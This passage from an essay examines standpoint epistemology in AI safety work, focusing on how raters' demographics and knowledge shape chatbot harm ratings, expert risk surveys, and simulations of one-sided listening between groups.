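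A defender of the warrant version could object that the sharing test is unfair because it excludes differences in priors. If someone's life makes a high prior reasonable, those differences are what the defender's claim is about. The objection has some force, and the answer depends on what makes the prior reasonable. If incidents on the ward make it reasonable, the nurse can share them as evidence. If the evidence permits a range of priors, as some philosophers believe, the evaluators could adopt hers without error, and her position explains only why she has it. The warrant version needs a prior that remains reasonable for the nurse and unreasonable for the evaluators after they have learned everything she can tell them, and none of these studies contains a clear example.

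They don't refute the warrant version either, because they compare professions and communities far more than genders, races or countries, the positions standpoint theorists have mostly written about.

### A subgroup analysis of the Delphi data

The Delphi panel was 68 per cent male. Of the 211 members whose region is known, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America and two came from Africa. Pew's survey found a large gap in general optimism between male and female AI experts. It would be worth knowing whether a similar gap exists in estimates of catastrophe, and whether it shrinks when people see one another's reasons.

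Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files link each answer to the respondent's gender, region and employer, anyone could check whether answers differ between these groups. If not, the team could run the analysis itself without identifying anyone. The adversarial collaboration is too small for this analysis, since splitting eleven people by gender would leave almost nothing to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files label participants by alias and camp.

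The analysis should treat the experts' choice of the three risks that concerned them most separately from their probabilities of catastrophe. The choice of risks can test the weak claim because all the experts could make it. The probabilities are relevant to the strong claim, especially how they changed between the first and last rounds. If a gap between men and women closed by the third round, that would fit the access version, though people might also have moved towards the average to avoid standing out. If the gap remained, the written reasons should be examined.

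Analysts could sort those reasons without knowing who wrote them. They could use the categories from *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI debates on a podcast, which divides arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. If the women who gave high probabilities were thinking of lost rights and the men who gave low ones were thinking of deaths, the dispute would be about the definition of catastrophe. Future rounds could also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk, as proposed by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That would distinguish an expert who says 10 per cent after weighing a lot of evidence from one who says it because there is no evidence to weigh.

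Analysts should choose a few comparisons in advance, because testing all 24 risks at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about one apparent gender gap by chance. They should also report results with and without adjusting for employer and field, and check whether the 58 experts who did not complete all three rounds differed from those who did.

Even then, the analysis could detect only large differences. If the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities have the same gender balance as the whole panel, about 32 are women and 82 are men. With a standard deviation of 26 points, the gap between them would have to be about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. No analysis of the existing data will help for African experts. Saeri and colleagues would need to recruit about a hundred of them to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference from the rest of the panel on this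 one risk.

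## Safety ratings by people of different backgrounds

The strong claim has its best chance in AI when people rate whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Whether a catastrophe happens doesn't depend on the forecasters' backgrounds, but whether an answer is harmful is harder to separate from the people who judge it. An engineer can check a log to see whether an agent deleted a file, but not to see whether a joke was demeaning. Companies find that out mostly by asking people to rate the answer, so their ratings are the evidence. If raters' social positions affect their judgements, they affect the data and not just the choice of topic.

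### From a rating to a safety score

Developers write a policy that defines what counts as harmful, and raters apply it. For example, raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries and languages, read a prompt, look at its accompanying image, read the model's response, and choose "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". They judge by the laws and customs of the country in question, consult written standards in borderline cases, and rate the severity of the harm on a five-point scale.

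There are often few raters. The benchmark's Malay and Tamil pool in Singapore had 15 people. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six university students labelled about 320 prompts each. They practised together on 30 prompts and then divided up the rest, so only one student rated each remaining prompt and nobody else could catch what that student missed.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers use safety ratings to label training data, to reward models during training and to evaluate the finished product. When several people rate the same answer, developers usually keep the majority's label. Language models now do some of the rating too, but the problem of whose judgement to use remains. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models rate answers about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on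 10 to 20 per cent of the answers.

### Seven votes to three

Suppose a chatbot suggests "the Clean-Up Crew" as a name for a youth football team. Seven of ten raters see nothing wrong with it. The other three belong to a minority community in the town, where a gang used that name when it drove families out of their homes. All three mark the answer as harmful, but it is recorded as safe by majority vote.

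Suppose a test has 100 answers. All ten raters consider 80 of them safe. On the other 20, seven raters say safe and the three from the affected community say unsafe. By majority vote, the company can truthfully publish a score of 100 per cent safe, although those three raters consider only 80 per cent safe. Averaging the individual ratings would give 94 per cent, which shows that some raters objected but not which ones. If the company also trains the model on the majority labels, it will reward the model for suggesting the name again.

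Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that most rating tasks use three to five people per conversation. If a group makes up 13 per cent of the population, a random panel of five will include nobody from it about half the time. The group will have a majority on about 2 per cent of such panels.

A more diverse panel would help, but "diverse" has several meanings. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish panels that match the population, panels with equal numbers from each group, and panels that favour people whom institutions have historically excluded. The football team's name would pass with a panel that matches the population but might fail with one that favours excluded people, so whoever recruits the raters can determine the result.

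### What the DICES raters disagreed about

Aroyo and colleagues built the public dataset DICES to study such splits. Its more balanced part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The same 123 American raters reviewed every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for careless work, which left 104, of whom 57 were women and 47 were men. Of these 104 raters, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

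Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe", whether the rater objected to a celebrity endorsement or to incitement. Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy per cent of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. That is plausible, but they picked this conversation from 350 as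 an illustration. With groups of 23 and 25 people, chance alone could produce a few gaps this large across that many conversations.

Homan and colleagues studied a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. They found that neither race nor gender made a clear difference to safety ratings by itself, but combinations of the two did. They estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

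In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A score above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. White men scored 1.26, mainly because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women scored 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Asking one of them for "the Asian women's view" would therefore have revealed little about the others. Each of these two groups had only nine people.

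The largest gap in DICES was between the crowd and a company safety expert, not between raters of different races or genders. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority rating differed from the expert's, which other experts had checked, on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4 per cent the reverse. The experts came from the staff who write the rating guidelines, so they may have understood the rules better, or they may have been stricter.

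### Beliefs matter more than race

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts and then answered questions about their own beliefs. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly on how racist the posts were. Beliefs predicted offensiveness ratings far better than race did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and these scores account for about a quarter of the variation between participants, compared with about 1 per cent for race.

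Participants with more racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to object to posts in African American English, so they can't simply have been more lenient raters. Sap and colleagues then tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

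Newer studies mostly find small demographic effects. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets of offensive and hateful comments in full and found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in either. Some characteristics mattered in combination with the text; for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suspect that these differences disappeared because the new analysis accounts for each rater's tendency to give high or low scores. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports detectable but generally small demographic effects on how people label election posts.

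Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that when DICES raters disagreed about the same conversation, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 1.7 per cent of the variation. The highest figure across their three datasets was 6.2 per cent, in a dataset whose raters came from 21 countries.

These percentages are less negligible than they sound. Suppose 56.5 per cent of one group and 43.5 per cent of another, equally large group call an answer unsafe. Group membership explains just 1.7 per cent of the variation, even though the groups' majorities disagree. Even the gap over the lynching tree explains only about 11 per cent of the variation among the Black and White raters. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that knowing someone's demographic profile hardly helps a language model predict that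 person's rating, but does help it predict a group's average, because averaging cancels out individual quirks.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Demographic labels predict individual ratings poorly, and most of the disagreement is between people with the same label. But a modest average difference between groups can change a majority vote, and the difference may be much larger for the few answers that concern a particular group.

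### Taste, threshold or knowledge

A gap in ratings is not enough to show that some raters know more than others, because some of it may be error. When Oesterling and colleagues reanalysed DICES, they found that some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something vile, even though the chatbot had responded safely and the task was to judge only the chatbot. In other cases, the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark, and some raters thought the chatbot should have objected instead.

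Once such errors and ambiguities are set aside, the remaining gap has three possible readings.

Ratings may differ because people have different tastes. In Sap and colleagues' study, participants with traditional values rated swearing as more toxic than other participants did, though everyone presumably knew what the words meant.

Raters may also have different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe. Two raters can agree on the chance that an answer will upset someone but disagree on whether that chance is high enough. This is another example of inductive risk.

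Or some raters may know how people in a community will take a phrase. The three raters who object to the name "Clean-Up Crew" know who used it before, and they expect some families to take it as a threat.

Only a difference in knowledge supports the strong claim. Differences in taste or threshold are differences in values, which don't support even the warrant version. The lynching tree example could reflect a difference in knowledge, taste or threshold, since White raters who knew the history just as well might still have judged the chatbot's reply more leniently.

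If women rate images as more harmful than men do because they know more about how images demean women, the gap should shrink when those images are left out. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes this test on ratings of AI-generated images. Women gave higher harm scores than men, and the difference was nearly identical after the researchers removed 350 items about sex and gender. The gap between White and non-White raters also stayed about the same without the 200 items about race and nationality. This looks much more like a difference in the threshold for calling an image harmful than special knowledge of one's own group.

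A better way is to compare the ratings with something outside them. Suppose a company follows up 100 answers and finds that 20 of them led to someone being hurt. In this invented example, three panels had rated all the answers beforehand:

| Panel | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Stricter raters | 16 of 20 | 26 of 80 |
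| Better-informed raters | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

The stricter raters catch more harmful answers but raise many more false alarms, and the ordinary raters could match them by lowering their threshold for flagging an answer. The better-informed raters catch just as many harmful answers without the extra false alarms. The follow-up is needed to tell whether a panel that flags more answers is stricter or better informed.

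For the Clean-Up Crew, the raters' answers could be checked against court records or a survey of two hundred residents who weren't among the raters. Raters should be asked a question whose answer can be shown to be wrong, such as how many residents would take the name as a threat. If they are asked whether the name is harmful, each may apply their own standard.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 Americans whether posts would be toxic to the group the posts were about. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, though any two sets of three people would disagree on some. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members reported.

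Majority voting can also label harmless speech as harmful. If seven outsiders object to a word that three raters from a group use affectionately among themselves, the majority label will be "harmful", and a filter trained on that label may delete the group's own conversations.

The pattern is some evidence that members and outsiders differ in what they know, because outsiders who were simply stricter would not be more lenient about one group. But it isn't conclusive, because Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as correct, which assumes that members know better. Three people can misjudge their own community, and surveying a few hundred other members would show how often they do.

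### Belonging to a group and holding a standpoint

Even if some raters know more, their demographic group may not be the reason. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) defend standpoint theory in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, but criticise AI developers who treat a demographic label as a standpoint. According to the achievement thesis, people gain a standpoint only through shared reflection, which many members of a marginalised group haven't done.

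Suppose the company replaces its three raters with six people from the same community who moved to town last year and have never heard of the gang. The panel now looks more representative but no longer has the information that mattered, and the company may be more confident in its verdict than before. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have thought about the problem.

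The small demographic effects in DICES are evidence only against automatic privilege, the crude view that group membership alone gives someone better knowledge. DICES recorded race, gender and age, but not whether anyone had taken part in a shared struggle or thought critically about racism. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs predict ratings better than race does, which also fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's warning, although a belief scale doesn't measure a standpoint either.

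Under this defence, no result could count against the theory if researchers decide who has a standpoint only after seeing who rated the answers correctly. They would need to identify those people beforehand, for instance by recruiting members of a tenants' association that had dealt with the gang. They could then compare how well these members, other people in the community and outsiders predict the answers to the survey of residents. If the members did no better than their neighbours, that would count against an advantage from standpoint in this case.

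Fazelpour and Fleisher also point out that much of their argument does not depend on standpoint theory, because people with different lives have different evidence. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the chatbot's output. If the evaluators all work alone and the majority decides, the developers will discard her warning as an outlier. The example fits the access version of the standpoint claim, because she could explain the risk to the others in a minute.

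### When raters explain their reasons

Researchers would run the sharing test on safety ratings by having raters explain their reasons to each other and then rate the answers again. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to collect reasons as well as labels. But nobody seems to have measured whether a gap between demographic groups in chatbot safety ratings shrinks after raters share their reasons. The closest studies either don't involve chatbots or don't compare demographic groups.

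In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussing policy reduced the distance between a group's two most extreme opinions by an average of 0.37 points in ordinary groups and 0.56 points in groups whose members had first reflected on their views with an AI system. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in which people rated streets and then discussed them in small groups. Some revised their ratings after noticing visual details they had missed, which fits the access version of the standpoint claim, while others reinterpreted the criteria.

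The toxicity annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026) also reviewed their labels alongside one another's, corrected their errors, and marked the disagreements that they couldn't attribute to an error or an earlier disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), raters who disagreed about a comment met in a chat room and tried to write a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements. Raters who agree on a guideline may only have settled on a common threshold, without any of them learning what a phrase means.

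Extra context does not reliably reduce disagreement between members of a group and outsiders either. Suvarna and colleagues showed raters the same posts again, with an invented comment before and after each one. Members and outsiders then disagreed less about posts concerning Black and Asian people, but more about posts concerning the other six groups. The study did not test whether seeing each other's reasons would reduce disagreement.

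A proper test would ask raters, before and after the discussion, whether the name is safe and how they expect residents to react, and would collect the second set of answers privately. If the seven raters change their predictions after hearing about the gang, the three had knowledge that they could share. If the seven now expect families to be frightened but still call the name safe, because they reserve "unsafe" for direct threats, the remaining disagreement is about where to set the threshold. The predictions matter more than the raters' explanations because, as Oesterling and colleagues warn, people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. A rater may know from experience that a name will frighten the neighbours and still explain the reason poorly.

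## Whether people outside a group cannot know or only fail to learn

Raters who still see nothing wrong with a football team's name after a discussion may be unable to understand the objection, or they may not have listened long enough. According to the limit version of the strong claim, some people cannot understand it. Philosophers have debated this mainly in relation to oppression, where limits on what outsiders can know seem most plausible.

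"Cannot" can mean that someone is unable to do something now or that they could never learn to do it. An evaluator who speaks only English cannot read a transcript in another language today, but could after two years of lessons. The claim that people outside a group cannot know something requires the second kind of inability, so a single outsider who comes to know it refutes the claim, however many others fail.

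### An excuse for ignorance

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls the limit version, as applied to oppression, the "strong epistemic disadvantage thesis". According to this thesis, people in dominant social positions face inescapable limits on what they can know about oppression they do not suffer, and these limits cover important matters as well as details. Tilton's example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who set out in *Down Girl* to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place but concentrated on straight white women. Manne wrote that if she went beyond this group, her privileged position would "inevitably" lead her to make a mess of it.

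Few standpoint theorists openly defend the thesis, but Tilton derives it from two claims that many of them make or seem to make. The first is that only members of a marginalised group can achieve that group's standpoint. Sharon Crasnow, for example, calls marginalisation necessary but not sufficient for achieving it. The second is that people without the standpoint will misunderstand important things. If both claims are true, no man can understand sexism well, however hard he studies.

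Tilton rejects the first claim and offers a counterexample to the thesis. In a 1975 book, the white feminist Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control. Angela Davis pointed out that Brownmiller had relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. But Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had criticised the same myth three years before Brownmiller's book and connected it to a second myth about the "bad black woman". Brownmiller's race helps to explain her mistake, because little in her own life made racism visible to her, but the mistake was not inevitable, since Lerner avoided it.

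This is good evidence against an absolute limit, at least on this subject, though it doesn't show that Lerner understood everything Davis understood. Lerner also wrote that Black women had "perceived this connection very clearly" and were early to fight lynching. Black women therefore seem to have had an advantage, and an outsider came to share the insight, as the access version predicts.

Tilton also argues that the thesis does political harm. If men cannot understand sexism, nobody can blame them for failing to. Charles Mills argued that white ignorance of racism lasts because people who benefit from it protect it, and that some white people overcome it. The thesis instead treats this ignorance as a misfortune for which nobody is to blame, and it leaves the work of explaining oppression to those who suffer most from it. These harms are reasons to examine the thesis carefully, but they don't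 show that it is false, because a convenient excuse can be true. Lerner's example is a better argument against it. Evaluators who said they could never understand how a warning sounds in the fourth language would have the same excuse, and they too could test it by asking the nurse to teach them.

### What experience adds

The philosopher Lidal Dror distinguishes a weak and a strong answer to the question of whether being oppressed gives people an advantage in understanding oppression. The weak answer is that marginalised people "tend to have" a better position for knowing how their marginalisation works, while the strong answer is that they have that position simply because of their social location. Larson (2026) quotes both answers in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*.

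Dror accepts only that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists some reasons for this tendency: they usually have more informative experiences of oppression, stronger incentives to learn about it, and contact with others who know about it. An outsider probably lacks all three but could make up for much of this with effort.

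*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) sets out Dror's argument against the strong answer. Dror imagines Jane, a white woman who is an expert on the Black civil rights movement. Jane knows every descriptive and moral fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States, but she has never faced discrimination as a Black woman. Dror grants that Jane can't know what that feels like, but finds it implausible that she therefore fails to understand how American racism operates. Oppression is wrong largely because of how people are treated, for instance unequally or with their freedom restricted, and outsiders can investigate that. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on how the experience feels.

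The example assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Dror stipulates that Jane has all the facts, but a defender of the limit version may doubt that anyone could collect them all without the experience. The example shows that someone who had the facts wouldn't also need the feelings, but whether outsiders can get the facts has to be judged from real cases like Lerner's.

Vanello defends a narrower limit, using the example of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom a senior scientist repeatedly molested. Wood developed back and neck pains, asked unsuccessfully for a transfer and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left after eight years. She could not describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim.

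Anyone can learn these facts. But Wood also had to fit what happened into her understanding of her own life, and Vanello argues that the pain of doing so is itself part of the wrong. People who have been through this understand an aspect of sexual harassment that others can only partly understand by listening and imagining. Vanello does not conclude that victims know more about harassment overall. Larson is more optimistic about listeners and argues that allies who really talk with members of an oppressed group can gain moral knowledge with the same content as the members' own. The two views may be compatible, since a listener could know everything Wood knows about why harassment is wrong without knowing what it was like to be her.

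It is plausible that people outside a group cannot know what the group's experiences are like to live through. This limit matters when someone has to convey a harm to others, but it restricts very little of what safety researchers usually measure. For example, evaluators can find out that patients ignore a polite warning, even if they may never know how it sounds to a frightened patient.

### Concepts that take practice

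Wood had difficulty with the form partly because the concept of sexual harassment was not yet available to her. Women later developed it by comparing experiences like hers. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, makes this process central to a defence of standpoint theory.

Toole first explains the advantage that a social position can give, using the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither has a special reason to trust her own answer. But if one has drunk too much wine, the other reasons better, and if one hasn't looked at the bill, the other has better evidence. Toole thinks marginalisation can give people both kinds of advantage, because they encounter more instances of oppression and get into the habit of noticing them.

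A standpoint requires something more, which Toole compares to professional training. A doctor and a patient may both read a file that records anxiety, a fast heart rate and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, while the doctor recognises high blood pressure. Similarly, someone with the concept of colorism, prejudice against darker skin, may notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. People without the concept could see the same covers but might miss the pattern.

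The training in Toole's account is consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences, look for patterns and name them. Outsiders can take part. Toole therefore concludes that being marginalised may be necessary for some advantages of a position, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint.

This is close to the access version, except that hearing a definition may not be enough. Toole points out that someone can have the concept of sexual harassment and still see an incident as harmless flirtation. A fair sharing test may therefore have to include practice. The nurse could explain the polite warning in five minutes, but the evaluators might need to work through fifty transcripts with her before they could spot one themselves. Their failure after only the explanation would be very weak evidence for the limit version.

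The comparison with training also has a weakness. An examiner can check a medical student's diagnosis with a blood pressure cuff, but Toole acknowledges that it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint. Without an independent check, trainers could count agreement with themselves as success.

### Who speaks for the group

Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement thesis for roughly this reason. Milanovich (2025) reports in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* that Bright suspects achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". An educated elite can then claim to speak for a marginalised group and dismiss members who disagree by saying they have not yet achieved the group's standpoint.

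Bright proposes dropping the achievement thesis and treating a group's standpoint on a question as whatever answer would win a majority vote among the marginalised people the question affects. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, Bright connects this idea to W. E. B. Du Bois and to work in the tradition of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied when majorities get things right. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

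The same arithmetic can work against the group. If a widespread false belief lowers each person's chance of being right to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Standpoint theorists have always worried about such beliefs, because an unjust society may teach the people it harms that their treatment is natural. Milanovich therefore argues that Bright has given up the theory's original purpose. People with a standpoint are supposed to examine how social structures have shaped their group's beliefs, as well as report those beliefs accurately. Milanovich thinks committing more deeply to the classic theory would remedy elitism better than abandoning the idea that a standpoint must be achieved.

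The chatbot example favours Milanovich. Patients who speak the fourth language take the warning as a kindness, so most would probably vote, wrongly, that the chatbot is safe. Bright could let them vote after hearing about the danger of bleeding, but somebody would have to decide what to tell them, which brings back part of the original problem. But Bright's complaint would be fair if the nurse announced what patients think without asking any of them. The survey of two hundred speakers is useful to both sides because it records what patients say they would do, without treating their verdict on the chatbot, or the nurse's, as final.

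Neither position needs the claim that outsiders cannot know what a group knows. An outsider can find out how a group would vote by asking its members, and Milanovich's main concern is whether people have examined their beliefs. Milanovich also points out that a social location need not be a demographic group. People who work at night in Seattle and in Kansas City learn many of the same things, such as how few coffee shops are open at midnight.

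### If every position is partial

Standpoint theorists hold that all knowledge is situated, meaning that everyone sees only part of the world from their position. They also hold that some positions give a better view than others. The tension between these two claims is called the bias paradox. Calling one view better seems to require an impartial standard, but if all knowledge is situated, nobody has one. If the nurse and the evaluators each judge by their own standards, each side will find its own view better.

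Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, reply that people do not have to choose between a view from nowhere and a relativism in which every view is right in its own terms. They cite the philosopher Kristina Rolin's contextualist theory of justification (2006). On this theory, nobody justifies everything at once. In any inquiry, people take some assumptions for granted until somebody gives a good reason to doubt them, and they judge the disputed claims against those assumptions. A standpoint theorist therefore has to show with evidence, for each question, that one position is better, but needs only standards that the people in the dispute already accept.

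Two people with poor eyesight can find out which of them read a distant sign correctly by walking up to it, although neither sees perfectly even up close. Similarly, the nurse and the evaluators agree that a warning has failed if most patients would take the painkiller anyway, and that agreement is enough for them to find out who judged the warning better.

Rolin's answer works as long as the two sides share enough standards. It does not establish the warrant version. Different communities take different things for granted, but as with Longino's background assumptions, each side can challenge the other's assumptions once they meet, and the contextualist theory does not guarantee that any difference will remain afterward.

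### A simulation of one-sided listening

Standpoint theorists usually trace the advantage of marginalised people to experience, concepts or critical reflection. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, shows that it could also come simply from who listens to whom. Wu simulated two groups of agents who are identical except that the dominant group ignores the other's findings.

One use of such models is to represent doctors choosing between two drugs. Everybody knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works either a little more often or a little less often, for example 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it is better. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence, between 0 and 100 per cent, that the new drug is better. Then every round goes as follows:

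1. Doctors who are more than 50 per cent confident in the new drug prescribe it, and the others prescribe the old one.
2. Each doctor treats a fixed number of patients and records the results.
3. The doctors share their results. Marginalised doctors use everybody's, while dominant doctors use only those from their own group.
4. Each doctor updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a new drug cures 60 per cent of patients if it is better than the old one and 40 per cent if it is worse. A doctor who is 70 per cent confident that it is better gives it to one patient, who is cured. Her confidence rises to (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 78 per cent. If the drug had failed, her confidence would have fallen to 61 per cent. Results from the old drug don't change her confidence, because they are equally likely whether the new drug is better or worse. A group that gives up on the new drug therefore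 stops producing evidence about it.

A simulation can end in three ways. Everyone may become more than 99 per cent confident in the truth. Everyone's confidence may drop to 50 per cent or below, so that nobody tries the new drug again. Or the marginalised group may learn the truth after the dominant group has given up. The dominant group can't remain the only one that knows the truth, because marginalised doctors would keep seeing its good results and catch up.

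Wu varied the size of the community (3, 6, 12 or 18 agents), the marginalised share (from a sixth to two thirds), the number of trials each agent ran per round (1, 5, 10 or 20) and the success rate of the better option (from 51 to 80 per cent). Wu ran each setting 10,000 times. In a second version, dominant agents discounted the marginalised group's findings instead of ignoring them.

| | Dominant group ignores the findings | Dominant group discounts the findings |
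|---|---|---|
| How often the marginalised group learns the truth, compared with the dominant group | More often | Equally often |
| How fast it learns the truth | Faster | Faster |
| How often it picks the better option along the way | More often | More often |
| The whole community, compared with one where everyone listens | Learns the truth less often and more slowly | Learns more slowly, with no consistent difference in how often |

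In the first version, the marginalised group learned the truth more often than the dominant group at every setting. In the second, both groups learned it equally often, because dominant agents still learn a little from every result and so a permanent split is impossible.

### Why the listeners do better

Part of the explanation is that the listeners have more data. Suppose each group has treated 300 patients with the new drug. The standard error of a proportion, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a proportion near one half, 300 observations give a standard error of √(0.25/300), or about 2.9 percentage points. The marginalised group can use all 600 observations, which reduces it to about 2.0 points.

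This can determine whether a group notices a small improvement. If the new drug really works 55 per cent of the time, a group with 300 observations has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a success rate below one half and thinking the drug is worse than the old one. With 600 observations, the chance is under 1 per cent.

More data can't be the whole explanation. The marginalised group usually learned the truth more often than a community of the same size in which everybody listened to everybody, even though members of both could use everyone's results. The exceptions were problems so easy that the agents solved them in about three rounds or fewer.

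Suppose six doctors start out 70 per cent confident in the new drug, which really works 60 per cent of the time, and each tries it on one patient. By bad luck, it fails for five of the six patients. If the doctors all take one another's results into account, their confidence falls to 32 per cent, they all go back to the old drug, and nobody ever finds out that they were wrong.

Suppose that three of the six are dominant doctors, and that their own patients had one success and two failures. They ignore the marginalised doctors' three results, so their confidence falls only to 61 per cent and they keep prescribing the new drug. The marginalised doctors use all six results and stop prescribing it. But they keep reading the dominant doctors' results, and once those include two more successes than failures, their confidence returns to 51 per cent and they start prescribing the drug again. The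 marginalised doctors benefit from the evidence that the dominant doctors produce by stubbornly continuing to prescribe it.

Wu also tested networks of 18 agents in which two agents were more likely to be connected if they belonged to the same group. Marginalised agents still learned the truth more often than dominant agents, even when they had only as many contacts or slightly fewer, though they generally took longer.

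### What the advantage depends on

In the simulation, the advantage goes to whichever group hears the other side without being heard, regardless of what oppression is like. That group is often the marginalised one, as with the fictional Blanche and her employers. But if the dominant group used the marginalised group's findings and kept its own secret, the two groups in the model would change places. Wu applies the idea to industrial scientists, who read academic papers but do not usually share their proprietary results. AI companies that did the same would have this advantage over the academics who study their products.

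The model also assumes that both groups are investigating the same question, that the answer is the same for everyone, and that the results are equally reliable. These assumptions suit a drug trial better than a dispute about whether a joke is demeaning. It also assumes that marginalised agents can get the dominant group's results, although exclusion from education and research is often part of being marginalised. Wu accepts that a marginalised group cut off from those results may learn worse than the dominant group, especially if it is small. In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, who brought this kind of model into philosophy, discusses how hard it is to tell when one applies to a real social system. The model involved no real doctors or data, and Wu offers its result as one possible explanation of why marginalised groups may know better.

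Within these assumptions, the model supports the access version. No agent's position prevents them from learning the truth, and a dominant agent who began to listen early enough would get the evidence that the marginalised agents have. One who began only after everyone had settled would have missed the earlier results unless somebody had kept them. The second version of the model is closer to the warrant version, because two agents with the same confidence draw different conclusions from the same result. It still doesn't support the warrant version, which requires both agents to reason well, because the dominant agent mistakenly discounts results that are as reliable as any others. Wu's model doesn't support the limit version either, which leaves only the narrow case that Vanello defends, understanding what a wrong is like for the person who suffers it.

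### Two communities that do not read each other

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and most papers in each field ignore the other. In Wu's terms, two groups that ignore each other are two smaller communities, and neither has the listener's advantage. Suppose each field has run 300 tests of whether a toxicity filter wrongly flags harmless posts in African American English. Each field's estimate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which it could reduce to 2.0 by combining the other's results with its own. The more serious danger is that one field's early results miss a problem by chance, so it drops the question and never learns that the other field later found one.

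If only one side reads the other's work, the model predicts that it will be better informed about the questions both sides study. If ethics researchers followed safety research while safety researchers ignored theirs, the ethics researchers would have an advantage that had nothing to do with their race or gender. Investigators could test for this advantage by asking people in both fields to predict the results of new experiments, and checking whether those who read both literatures do better than colleagues with similar training who read only one.

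Merging the two fields completely might not be the best remedy. In Zollman's original model, communities with fewer connections learned the truth more slowly but more often, because a run of misleading results was less likely to persuade everyone at once. Wu notes that later work by Rosenstock and colleagues found no such benefit in much of the range of settings they tried, so Zollman's result is more a reason for caution than a rule against merging. A funder could encourage both fields to read each other's work and still pay a few teams to keep testing ideas that look unpromising given the combined results.

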